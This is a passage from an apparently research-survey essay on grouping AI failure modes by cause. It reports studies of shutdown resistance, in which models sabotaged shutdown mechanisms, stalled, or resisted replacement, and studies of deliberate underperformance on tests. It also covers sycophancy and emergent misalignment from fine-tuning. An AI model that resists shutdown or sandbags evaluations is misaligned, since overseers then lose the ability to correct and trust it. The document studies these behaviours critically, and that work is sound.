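Finally, the researchers measured success by whether descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses helped people decide when to use it. They asked 20 people, recruited among doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, with "uncertain" as a third option. Participants then learned Mozannar and colleagues' descriptions and answered again for the same 20 questions. Eighteen of the 20 participants scored higher the second time,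 a large and statistically significant improvement (Cohen's d of 0.88, p = 0.0009).

The score, however, partly measures whether people apply the descriptions as intended. The researchers added five questions that matched none of the descriptions, and participants had to recognize this. Accuracy on these questions rose from 0 to 63 percent. If they made up a quarter of everyone's questions, that rise alone added about 16 points to the average score. The total gain was 20 points for people without a graduate-level background in computer science and 11 for those with one, so these five questions may account for most of the improvement.

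On the remaining questions, the effect varied by subject. Participants' accuracy in predicting the model's failures rose from 13 to 87 percent for questions about global facts, but fell from 64 to 12 percent for moral scenarios. They had learned that the model is good at sociology and apparently assumed that this included moral questions, so even a correct description can make predictions worse if people apply it too widely. The study also had no control group that answered the questions twice without useful teaching in between.

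People can evidently learn descriptions of failure clusters. Whether this helps them depends on how they use the model, and neither experiment showed that they answered more questions correctly.

### How well experts agree

A comparison with expert categories also depends on how consistently experts use them. MAST is a well-known handmade taxonomy of failures in multi-agent AI systems. In 2025, six experts read 200 transcripts from seven systems, with an average length of more than 15,000 lines per transcript, and identified 14 failure modes in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and verification of the result. Three annotators then independently labeled 15 transcripts, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88.

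Kappa corrects agreement for chance. If $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance, then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

If annotators agree on 80 percent of cases and would agree on 50 percent by chance, their kappa is 0.6. A kappa of 0.88 is very high, but 15 transcripts is a small sample.

Other teams have found less agreement. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people with software backgrounds practiced on examples, then chose a main category for each failure from four derived from MAST. Their kappa was 0.62 (Fleiss's version, for more than two annotators). Agreement may be lower partly because picking one main category is harder when several apply. In *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students with experience in agent safety labeled the failure modes of 50 unsafe runs, and their labels matched the final ones 67.3 percent of the time on average.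 The researchers attribute the mismatches to categories that are close in meaning.

Agreement also depends on the evidence a failure leaves. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports that annotators agree more easily when there is a concrete trace, such as a program that contradicts the agent's report, than when they have to judge how well the agent reflected on its own work. Many failures that matter for safety require this second kind of judgment.

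Disagreement between experts limits what a convergent test can show. If two experts agree on 67 percent of failures, a clustering that matches the first expert's labels exactly will match the second's on only 67 percent. An evaluator with labels from a single source can't tell whether a mismatch is the algorithm's mistake or the expert's.

People can read too much into labels even when annotators apply them consistently. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) used the MAST modes to sort more than 1,600 failed runs from experiments in which one model could consult a stronger one. The paper sensibly notes that the labels don't show which consultation caused a failure. But it also describes the main label as the dominant reason a run failed, which is a causal claim that agreement between annotators can't support.

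### When the experts are wrong

Defenders of clustering can object that a mismatch with expert categories proves little, because experts only categorize the failures they have seen. MAST's expert categories support this objection, because they don't cover some failures described in other papers. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) distinguishes 65 types of failure, drawn from the research literature and from problems reported on the software-sharing platform GitHub. Types with no counterpart in MAST account for 63 percent of the GitHub cases. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) deals with agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Some of these agents' failures can't occur in the systems MAST describes, and three MAST modes, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise between these agents.

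A cluster that matches none of the 14 MAST modes could therefore be a discovery. How often this happens is uncertain, because deciding whether a category has a counterpart in MAST takes judgment. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* checked 50 cases one by one and found that MAST could not express 78 percent of them, while its comparison of types implied 66 percent for the same cases. The two methods gave the same answer for 36 of the 50.

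The objection is right, but an evaluator who dismisses the experts when they disagree with a cluster can't cite them as confirmation when they agree. The evaluator needs other evidence to choose between the two groupings, just as DNA settled the disagreement among anatomists about how closely crocodiles and birds are related. If a cluster groups failure B with F but an expert groups it with A, the evaluator can test whether removing the user's opinion or supplying medical facts fixes B.

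### When language models write and grade the categories

These studies often rely too heavily on language models, using them both to create categories and to evaluate them. In the robot study, o4-mini formed the clusters, assigned the failures to them and graded the results. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) acknowledges using language models both to construct its taxonomy and to evaluate it. ErrorMap also used one model to create its categories and another to check them. When the model grading a description tends to use the same phrases as the model that wrote it, the grader may accept the description because the wording is familiar.

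Desai and colleagues found that using a language model as judge made benchmarks more alike than sharing a concept did, which suggests that this is a serious concern.

Checking the judge against people can answer part of the objection. In the teaching study, o3-mini's ratings differed from a human's by only 0.05 points on average on the five-point scale, with a weighted kappa of 0.84. This agreement is good, but it covers only the descriptions from the Direct method. Deciding whether two short phrases describe the same school topic is also easier than deciding why a robot dropped a pot. Gupta and colleagues regraded Gemini's explanations of real failures with the judge and prompt from an earlier study, and got 55 percent instead of 57. So the figure doesn't depend much on the choice of judge, but two language models can share a bias.

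It is safer to test the clusters on an outcome that no language model grades, like the robot's collisions or the detector's accuracy on new photos. Chatbot evaluators can copy the photo experiment by having people who haven't seen the failures read a cluster's name and write new questions that fit it, along with ordinary questions on the same topics, all with answers that can be checked against a key. If the model fails no more often on the questions that fit the name than on the ordinary ones, the name doesn't describe a weakness of the model, however well the cluster matches anyone's categories.

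## Failures that look alike but have different causes

Failures in a cluster can have different causes even when the cluster matches experts' categories and helps people predict failures, just as unrelated species can evolve similar traits. Developers need to know the cause of each failure because it determines which repair will work.

### Three levels of mechanism

A developer can explain the same failure at three levels. In failure B, for example, the assistant agreed with a user who was sure that antibiotics cure colds:

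| Level | Possible mechanism | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Condition in the task | The user states a false belief | Ask again without the belief |
| State inside the model | Some components carry the user's opinion and outweigh the right answer | Disable those components |
| Training | People who rated the model's answers preferred agreement | Train again with different ratings |

All three explanations can be true at once, but two failures can share a mechanism at one level and differ at another. For example, two models might give in to the same confident user but have learned to do so from quite different training data.

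Conditions in the task are the easiest causes to test. *Why Did My Model Do That?* investigated odd behavior in AI agents and found that changing the prompt or the environment was by far the best of its methods for checking a suspected cause. The paper adds that it is hard to know what else such a change affects.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models deliberately trained on short replies that treat the model's continued operation as worth preserving, for instance because a shutdown would lose unfinished work. With the strongest version of this training, the behavior carried over to longer conversations about shutdown and replacement. So this kind of training can cause the behavior, though other models may have acquired it another way.

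### Why failures have no family tree

Biologists can place most organisms in a single tree of descent because lineages mostly split and rarely merge. None of the three levels provides a single tree like this for failures.

Training comes closest to ancestry, because it is the model's history and a new model often starts from an older one. But a tree of model versions classifies models rather than failures, because one failure is not the parent of another. A single answer also depends on a vast number of training examples and several stages of training, so its history is more like that of bacteria that take up genes from their neighbors. Training a model on one narrow fault can also produce very different faults, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

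Conditions in the task combine freely. A user can be confident and wrong about a drug that the model has no information about, so one failure can involve both pressure from the user and missing information. The conditions therefore form a grid, and arranging them as a tree requires choosing which one to divide by first. The same is true of the components inside the model, since each answer uses many of them and other answers reuse them.

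An evaluator who says two failures have the same cause therefore has to specify at what level they share it and how precise the description of the cause is meant to be.

### Kinds held together by a mechanism

The philosopher Richard Boyd described a type of natural kind, the homeostatic property cluster, that does not require a tree. Its members share many properties, none of them essential, and some mechanism causes those properties to occur together. For example, interbreeding and similar living conditions keep the members of a species alike, but a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger.

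"Pleases the user" would be a kind in Boyd's sense if one mechanism led a model to confirm false beliefs, leave out unwelcome advice and drop correct answers when challenged. A developer who saw one of these behaviors could then expect the others. Boyd's standard suits failure modes because it requires that properties occur together and that something explains why. A clustering algorithm can provide evidence only that they occur together.

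Philosophers have raised several objections. Carl Craver points out that how finely people describe a mechanism depends on what they want to explain. Two failures may share the mechanism "pressure from the user outweighs the evidence" and still differ in every detail of how that happens. Marc Ereshefsky and Mohan Matthen object that a theory built around similarity neglects systematic differences within a species, such as those between caterpillars and butterflies. Matthew Slater thinks the mechanism is unnecessary, because properties that reliably occur together already support predictions.

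Slater's point is fair for an evaluator who only wants to predict failures, but a developer who wants to repair them has to act on their causes. Craver's objection is harder to answer, and it comes up repeatedly in experiments on language models.

### False statements with and without the knowledge

Mistral-7B, a small language model, correctly answered that the Java Trench is part of the Indian Ocean. Given a different prompt with instructions to be factual and precise, it answered the Pacific. Someone who saw only the second answer would probably conclude that the model didn't know.

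In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three small models each question six times with a neutral prompt. They counted a model as knowing the answer if it was right every time and as ignorant if it was never right, and they left out the questions in between. They then asked the known questions again in other settings, for example after showing the model a few wrong answers to other questions. The models got between 4 and 24 percent of these questions wrong.

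To correct the errors, the researchers began the prompt with a sentence asking for factual, precise answers "regardless of any issues in the text". This corrected between 9 and 51 percent of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model and setting, but only about 1 to 3 percent of the errors they made because they didn't know it.

The contrast is large, but the repair doesn't show what caused the first kind of error. The repair's wording is close to the prompt that made Mistral misplace the trench, and Simhi and colleagues report that other wordings work equally well. A model that has learned an answer gives it under most prompts, so almost any change to the prompt may restore the answer.

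In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) call a false answer a semantic illusion if some rewording, instruction or sampling setting produces the right answer without adding information. They call it a confabulation if none does and the model never expresses doubt. They tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting false answers, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The seven methods that rely on signs of uncertainty corrected 29.5 percent of the semantic illusions they detected and 3.9 percent of the confabulations.

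This result doesn't seem circular, even though an error counts as a semantic illusion only if something can correct it, because the label predicts the success of repairs that played no part in assigning it. Kim and colleagues point out that the methods were given only the original question, and that the gap also appears with methods that don't rephrase anything.

The boundary between the two kinds is less secure. More rephrasings can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so lucky guesses accumulate on one side. Suppose a model has no idea of the answer and guesses right 2 percent of the time. After 30 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct guess is

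$$1-0.98^{30}\approx 0.45$$

Kim and colleagues find that the labels stabilize after about ten rephrasings, but stable labels can still include lucky guesses. Simhi and colleagues use a stricter rule that largely avoids lucky guesses by excluding questions that a model gets right half the time. Because knowledge comes in degrees, both teams had to choose a threshold for what counts as knowing.

"Ignorance" also only partly explains these errors. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that invited the models to say "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36 to 4 percent of all wrong answers, and most of them became expressions of uncertainty. These errors had required both a missing fact and a readiness to answer anyway, and a developer could work on either. Methods that fetch outside information corrected only about 20 percent of the confabulations, even though missing facts were supposed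 to cause them. Kim and colleagues suspect that the methods often fail to fetch the missing fact. Putting that fact into the prompt by hand would show whether they are right.

### Sycophancy comes apart

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them, sounds like a single fault. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether it is one inside the model. They wrote arithmetic and factual questions to which the model knew the answer, and varied whether the user's claim was true and whether the reply praised the user. For each behavior, they averaged the model's activations over examples with the behavior and subtracted the average over examples without it:

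$$w=\frac{1}{|D^+|}\sum_{x\in D^+}h(x)-\frac{1}{|D^-|}\sum_{x\in D^-}h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of activations for example $x$, and $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the two sets of examples. Adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations while the model answers should make the behavior more frequent, and subtracting it should make it less frequent. If agreement and praise had the same mechanism, changing one would change the other.

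Mostly it didn't. The table shows the effect in percentage points, averaged over the model's layers:

| Model | Behavior the researchers changed | Effect on that behavior | Largest effect on another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | agreeing with a false claim | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | praising the user | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | agreeing with a false claim | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | praising the user | 38.8 | 7.9 |

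Agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones can look identical in the text, but their internal directions also diverged. In Qwen's early layers the two directions were almost the same, with a cosine of 0.99, but by layer 25 the cosine was 0.07. Part of this difference may reflect only that one claim is false and the other true. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty in general. Their evidence on praise comes from artificial examples, because they had no natural test of flattery.

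Even agreement with false claims may have more than one mechanism. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied questions that a model answers correctly by itself but gets wrong once the user names a wrong answer. They ran the model with and without the user's answer, then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the run without it into the run with it. Attention heads are components that move information from one part of a text to another. The researchers measured how much each copy restored the correct answer.

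In Llama-3.1-8B, a small set of early attention heads carried the user's opinion. Disabling a few of them removed most of the sycophancy and left accuracy on ordinary questions nearly unchanged. Eight of the ten most influential early heads stayed the same when the user described the answer instead of naming it, and when the user stated the opinion only after the model had replied.

When the user offered no answer and only said "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", only four of the top ten heads stayed the same. Some of the new heads seemed to suppress the model's first answer, whereas the original ones promoted the user's answer. Clustering the transcripts would probably put both cases together, because in both the user objects and the model abandons a correct answer.

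Four shared heads out of ten is still a lot. Chen and colleagues took these heads from the 544 in the first 17 layers of a model with 32 heads per layer, and two unrelated lists of ten would share about 0.2 heads on average. So the two forms of giving in have partly the same mechanism, and whether to count them as one failure mode or two depends on the repair. A developer who plans to disable heads should treat them separately, but one who plans to add "keep your answer unless the user gives a reason" to the instructions might not need to. The three models in the study have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may work differently.

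### Resistance to shutdown

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models. While working through simple problems, the models received notice that they were about to be shut down, and some sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to finish. The highest sabotage rate was 97 percent, for a model with explicit instructions not to interfere.

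It is tempting to call this self-preservation. For Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, researchers rebuilt the test and changed the instructions given to Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's very next action was the one that triggered the shutdown:

| What the model learned | Compliant runs |
|---|---|
| No instruction in advance about shutdown | 7% |
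| It should allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions. In the second condition, whenever Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its work. The researchers concluded that unclear instructions explain the behavior better than a drive to survive does. They don't rule out such a drive, and say that this environment is too noisy to measure a mild one.

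Schlatter and colleagues had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced resistance without eliminating it. The researchers at Google DeepMind tested that wording and found that it worked less well than their own. The disappearance of resistance has therefore been shown only for particular instructions and three models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) casts more doubt on the original finding, suggesting that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

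A reader of the Google DeepMind post objected that a clear instruction may override a cause without removing it. The model could still reason that staying on is useful for almost any goal, and allow the shutdown only because it currently cares more about instructions. One of the researchers replied that a simpler explanation is enough: the model follows instructions and notices that a shutdown would stop this particular task. The last row of the table supports the reply, because the model complied there without the clarified instructions once it had nothing left to finish. But the objector considers reasoning from an unfinished task to be the very mechanism to worry about. The two agree on what happened but describe the mechanism at different levels of generality.

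Newer tests suggest that models fail to stop for several reasons. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded agent work and gave seven recent models a way to check that a request was genuine. The models failed to stop in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of cases, depending on the type of work. Two models showed opposite trends as requests came later in the work. On command-line tasks, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to stop in 21.6 percent of cases when the request came early and 2.9 percent when it came late, largely because it called fewer of the late requests suspicious. On software repairs, DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate rose from 1.6 percent early on to 6.1 percent near the end, when it more often replied that the work was nearly finished.

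Suspicion does not seem to be the only cause of the resistance, because in conversations with software developers, 60.8 percent of the failures to stop came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. The model Kimi K3, for instance, confirmed a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it. The reason it gave was that its finished repair was still "unsubmitted", but Biyani and colleagues warn that the reasons models give don't establish their motives.

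In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed the scenarios to see which reasons disappeared. They defined self-preservation purely by behavior, as any action an agent takes to prevent, delay or reverse its own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. Fifteen models did this in 26.4 percent of 6,944 test runs. The agent cited its own fate in 37 percent of these cases, its task in 30 percent and other people in 19 percent.

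In a controlled set of scenarios, the researchers then removed one pressure at a time. The figures are shares of all runs:

| Change to the scenario | Resists, citing its own fate | Resists, citing the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 12% |
| The agent faces restriction, not deletion | 3% | 12% |
| The work is less likely to fail without the agent | about 10% | about 6% |
| The agent has less freedom in how it works | about 10% | about 6% |

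Each change reduces one kind of resistance without affecting the other, which would be surprising if both came from the same mechanism. This pattern is also better evidence than the stated reasons alone, because it shows that those reasons predict what happens when the situation changes.

Paired scenarios also suggest that similar failures can have different causes. Agents deliberately failed a knowledge test in 24 percent of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5 percent when it had no such consequence. A coding agent told to uninstall itself resisted in 10 percent of runs, but in 54 percent when its memory also held the only copy of a clinic's patient notes. The same definition therefore covers both self-protection and protecting patients' notes.

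Sorting the runs by what the agents did would miss that the form of their resistance depended on how the scenario was designed. Agents usually agreed and then stalled when they had to carry out the step themselves, but when the step was already scheduled, they mostly objected openly and sometimes canceled it.

The controlled scenarios all follow one storyline, and Zhang and colleagues pooled the models, which differ. Restricting the agent instead of deleting it cut successful resistance by 39 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, while none of the changes had much effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some cases may not be resistance at all. Haiku often handed the decision back to the human, which can be a sensible thing to do. *Model Incrimination* makes the general point that a worrying action can come from mere confusion, and UK AISI, in *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, likewise acknowledges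 that such behavior often has a harmless explanation. (AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute.)

### ProbeAgent

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAgent*, tried to automate this kind of testing and to group failures by the causes it supports. Yue Huang also led the work on PROBELLM, the earlier system that clusters wrong answers to questions. The new system deals with agents and works as follows:

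1. A language model turns a benchmark task into a new task with its own working environment and automatic checker. The system accepts the task only if a reference solution passes, doing nothing fails, and a reviewing model finds no flaw.
2. When an agent fails the task, a model explains the failure. It names the wrong or missing action, the stage at which it happened, the condition that triggered it and a correction.
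3. The system builds "sibling" tasks, which keep the suspected trigger but change such things as the subject, the data or the file format. The same agent attempts them, and a model judges whether the same error returns.
4. The system groups failures with similar explanations and writes a description of each group, which has to fit all the members and exclude the most similar outsiders.

Suppose an agent adds up figures in a spreadsheet but stops before saving the required report. A related task might ask it to query a database and save the result to a file. If the agent again stops without saving, this supports the explanation that it stops too early. A wrong calculation or a failed attempt to save would not support that explanation.

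Building sound tasks was hard. In 1,451 construction rounds, the first two checks rejected 349 candidates and the reviewing model rejected another 638. In 255 rounds, the checker required something the instructions didn't mention, so an agent could be marked as failing without having done anything wrong. A manual check of 20 accepted environments still found six with a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format.

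The researchers ran 22 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that lets a model act as an agent. Of 239 explanations proposed for testing, 119 reached the sibling stage:

| Result in the sibling tasks | Verdict | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The error returned in at least two thirds of them | agent behavior | 20 |
| It returned in some, but fewer than two thirds | weak | 26 |
| It returned in none | task-specific | 48 |
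| The agent attempted fewer than three | unverified | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough siblings, about half described an error that never recurred. This is a concern for any method that clusters written explanations without testing them, as most of the methods discussed so far do.

However, an error that doesn't recur on the sibling tasks isn't necessarily task-specific. The explanation of the error may be wrong, or the siblings may not have preserved its trigger. The agent may also make the mistake only occasionally. If it makes the mistake in 10 percent of attempts and gets three attempts at each of three siblings, the chance of never seeing the error is $0.9^9$, or 39 percent.

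If an error recurs across the siblings, that is evidence of a habit, but it doesn't identify the trigger. All the siblings contain the suspected trigger, so the test has no comparison without it. If an agent forgets to save its work on every kind of task, for example, the error would recur whatever trigger the explanation named. Identifying the trigger would also require testing the agent with it removed.

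#### From explanations to groups

To group the failures, Huang and colleagues embed the explanations and link pairs that are similar enough, with a model deciding many of the doubtful cases. Links can form chains, in which each failure resembles the next but the two ends have little in common. The system therefore checks every group $K$ as a whole. The average similarity between its members has to exceed the similarity between any member and any outsider by a margin $\mu$:

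$$\frac{1}{\binom{|K|}{2}}\sum_{\{r,r'\}\subset K}\mathrm{sim}(r,r')\;-\max_{r\in K,\;r'\notin K}\mathrm{sim}(r,r')\;\geq\;\mu$$

The system splits groups that fail this check. Without it, 505 groups collapsed into 23, one of which held 650 of the 961 failures. The researchers also had a model assign new failures to groups by their descriptions. A second comparison confirmed 91.8 percent of these assignments with the check and 78.0 percent without it.

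The check also favors very small groups. One similar failure outside a large group is enough to break it up, while a group with only one failure doesn't have to pass the check. In the full set of 1,244 failures, 361 of the 565 groups contain a single failure. Such a group may be a real discovery, but it can't show that several failures have a common cause. Raising the margin $\mu$ from 0.02 to 0.05 also increases the number of groups from 565 to 659.

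Huang and colleagues also sorted the 961 failures into eight fixed categories, and the 264 failures in the category "incomplete" belonged to 163 of the finer groups. Some of the distinctions clearly matter, such as whether an agent planned an action without taking it or did the work without delivering the file. But each group contains only about 1.6 of these failures on average. Any method that makes tiny groups would split the category this way, so 163 is not a count of causes.

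One model, GPT-5.6-sol, built the tasks, explained the failures, compared pairs and wrote the descriptions. It also assigned the new failures to groups and then confirmed its own assignments. The 91.8 percent score therefore measures the model's consistency with itself, and it excludes failures the model assigned to no group. A simpler version that linked failures by embedding similarity alone scored 92.1 percent, so the model's judgments about the causes of paired failures made no visible difference to the score.

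Two human annotators, who could read the full record of each run, checked 30 failures. They accepted 28 and 26 of the assigned descriptions, and each rejected 25 of 30 similar descriptions from other groups. This is decent evidence that the descriptions fit what the agents did. The sibling tests address whether the descriptions also name the cause, but 404 of the 565 groups have no such test.

#### Shared failures in related agents

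Closely related agents may have more failures in common, much as biologists expect related species to have more features in common. Huang and colleagues compared nine pairs of agents that differed only in model version or only in harness. Four of the nine pairs (44 percent) shared at least one group of failures, compared with 26 of the 181 other pairs (14 percent).

The result is suggestive, but it comes from only nine pairs, several of which involve the same agent. When the researchers counted only completed runs, one of the four pairs no longer showed any overlap. The nine pairs also started from the same four benchmark tasks. If some of the other pairs worked on different tasks, they had fewer chances to fail in the same way.

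### The repair test

If a group of failures has a common cause, a repair developed on some of them should also help the rest of the group, but not change failures outside it. The imaging researchers who clustered failures by their gradients used a version of this test, with further training as the repair. The test works equally well when the repair is a change to the prompt or to the model's internals.

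With the eight invented failures, a developer could write an instruction that stops the assistant from giving in on B and F, then test it on the remaining members, D and H, where the assistant omitted a blood test and a security check to please the user. Testing on D and H matters because an instruction can fix B and F by mentioning antibiotics and bugs. The outsiders are A, C, E and G, where the assistant lacked the knowledge. They should include some that resemble the members, such as A, which is another false statement about medicine.

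A good repair also has limits. Yuan and Qian (2026), in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, improve prompts automatically by generating four kinds of new task from each failure mode. Applied to failure B, they might look like this:

| Kind of task | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Positive: the repair should carry over | A user is sure that a faulty contract is valid | disagree |
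| Negative: it should not apply | A user firmly prefers a formal tone | go along |
| Boundary: one detail changes the answer | A user is sure that antibiotics cure strep throat | agree |
| Stress: distractions surround the same problem | The user with the cold adds a long, irrelevant article | disagree |

An assistant that now contradicts everyone would pass the first and last rows and fail the other two. Yuan and Qian also give an example in which the shared cause is far from obvious. An agent followed five of six suitable artists on Spotify and accepted two of ten suitable requests on the payment app Venmo. In both cases, it had read only the first page of results. A repair that worked on one app but not the other would count against this explanation.

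The test can mislead in several ways. Some failures disappear when the agent tries again, so the developer has to rerun them without the repair for comparison. A broad repair, such as switching to a stronger model, may fix failures both inside and outside the group, in which case it isn't evidence that the group shares a cause. Even a repair that helps only the group may act on several causes at once. For example, earlier researchers reduced "sycophancy" as a whole by changing a model's activations, even though its parts are separable. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that this works because a direction computed from mixed examples overlaps with the direction of each part.

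A failed repair is also ambiguous. If a model accepts a confident user's false claim about a drug it doesn't know, the failure may persist until the developer fixes both the model's tendency to yield to pressure and the gap in its knowledge. The failure belongs in both groups, but trying each repair separately would suggest that it belongs in neither.

ProbeAgent already records most of what the test needs, including a proposed correction for every failure and the most similar cases outside each group. Huang and colleagues could take the correction from one failure in a group, then rerun the group's other members and those outside cases with and without giving it to the agent. The 33 groups already judged "agent behavior" would be a good place to start, excluding any with only one member.

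## Failures that look different but share a cause

Grouping failures by surface features can also separate ones that share a cause, much as grouping animals by overall similarity separates birds from crocodiles. The best-known case in language models is from 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. It praised dictators, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and told users to electrocute themselves. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

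### Training on one fault

The researchers fine-tuned a finished model, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security hole. They then asked the model unrelated questions and had another model judge the answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 percent of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate because, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the researchers picked the eight questions afterwards for "showcasing interesting behavior".

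Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. The misalignment also largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. Clustering the code itself would group both sets of insecure examples together, although only one set caused misalignment on other subjects.

Other training data can have the same effect as insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank.

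The original result with code has been hard to reproduce in smaller models. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models became misaligned in both of their training runs, and those two have more than 200 billion parameters. Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model gave more misaligned answers after training on the educational version (4.5 to 8.0 percent) than after training on insecure code (1.8 to 5.2 percent), the reverse of the original result. Training on bad advice causes misalignment in much smaller models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) reports rates of 27 to 35 percent in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice.

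Details of the training data matter too. In Rao, Gong and colleagues' *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a model trained on risky financial advice seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe advice, and then resisted further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

### A direction that several models share

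If one cause lies behind such different misbehavior, removing it should stop all of it. Soligo and colleagues (2025) tested this with a direction in activation space. They computed it from a misaligned model's good and bad answers, with the same subtraction of averages that Vennemeyer and colleagues used for sycophancy. Adding the resulting vector to the activations of the original model made that model misaligned. To remove the direction from a model, one subtracts from its activations $h$ whatever part of them lies along the vector $\hat v$, scaled to length 1:

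$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

Removing the direction improved the behavior of many other misaligned models, including ones trained on different data. The directions computed separately from those models were also alike, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubted that this holds for every training set. They computed directions for two models with 32 billion parameters, Olmo and Qwen, after several kinds of training:

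| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | bad medical advice, risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | bad medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | risky financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | bad medical advice, unpopular tastes in art and music | 0.80 |
| Qwen | bad medical advice, the same advice rewritten as code | 0.46 |

The last row shows that format alone accounts for part of the difference, since the content is the same. A low cosine also doesn't exclude a shared cause. Suppose each of two directions consists of a common part of length 1 and a private part of length $k$, at right angles to everything else. Their cosine is then

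$$\frac{1}{1+k^2}$$

When each model's private part is three times as long as the part they share, the cosine is only 0.1, even though the shared part may matter.

Li and colleagues' removal test is stronger evidence against a direction shared with insecure-code models. Their Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave 4.48 percent misaligned answers. Removing its own direction cut this to 1.30 percent, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28 percent. The test covers one model with a low initial rate, so it isn't conclusive. Still, it leaves the shared direction well supported for models trained on bad advice but doubtful for those trained on insecure code, where this research began.

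### Persona features

Wang and colleagues looked for something more specific than an average difference. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large stock (2.1 million in this case). The search went like this:

1. Run GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on 44 test questions, and keep the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
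2. Add each feature to the original model to see whether it causes misalignment, and subtract it from the misaligned models to see whether it reduces misalignment.
3. Keep the ten with the strongest effects, and read the texts in which each is most active.

The strongest feature is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Its activity had risen in every misaligned model they examined, whether trained on code or advice, and perfectly separated those models from the ones trained on correct answers.

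In Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues' *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), adding single persona features to four open models produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. Subtracting them brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rates. These results fit the idea of one cause better than Li and colleagues' cosine similarities do, perhaps because a single feature leaves out the parts of each model's direction that other models don't share. The two studies also used different models, so neither refutes the other.

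Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it is first trained on. Bad advice is more likely to come from a bad character, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the model's representations of such characters. The model then starts to imitate their other behavior too.

Nadaf's experiment tests this more strictly, because the extraction took place before any harmful fine-tuning. The untouched model read the same answers twice, once with an introduction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once as carefully cautious. The words of each answer were identical, so the difference in activations reflects who the model was told is speaking. Nadaf then removed or added the few directions that captured this difference:

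| Intervention | Persona directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Removed throughout fine-tuning | misalignment falls from 27.7% to 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Added to the untouched model | rises with the dose, up to 45.4% | no misalignment |
| Removed after fine-tuning | falls by about a third | no reduction |

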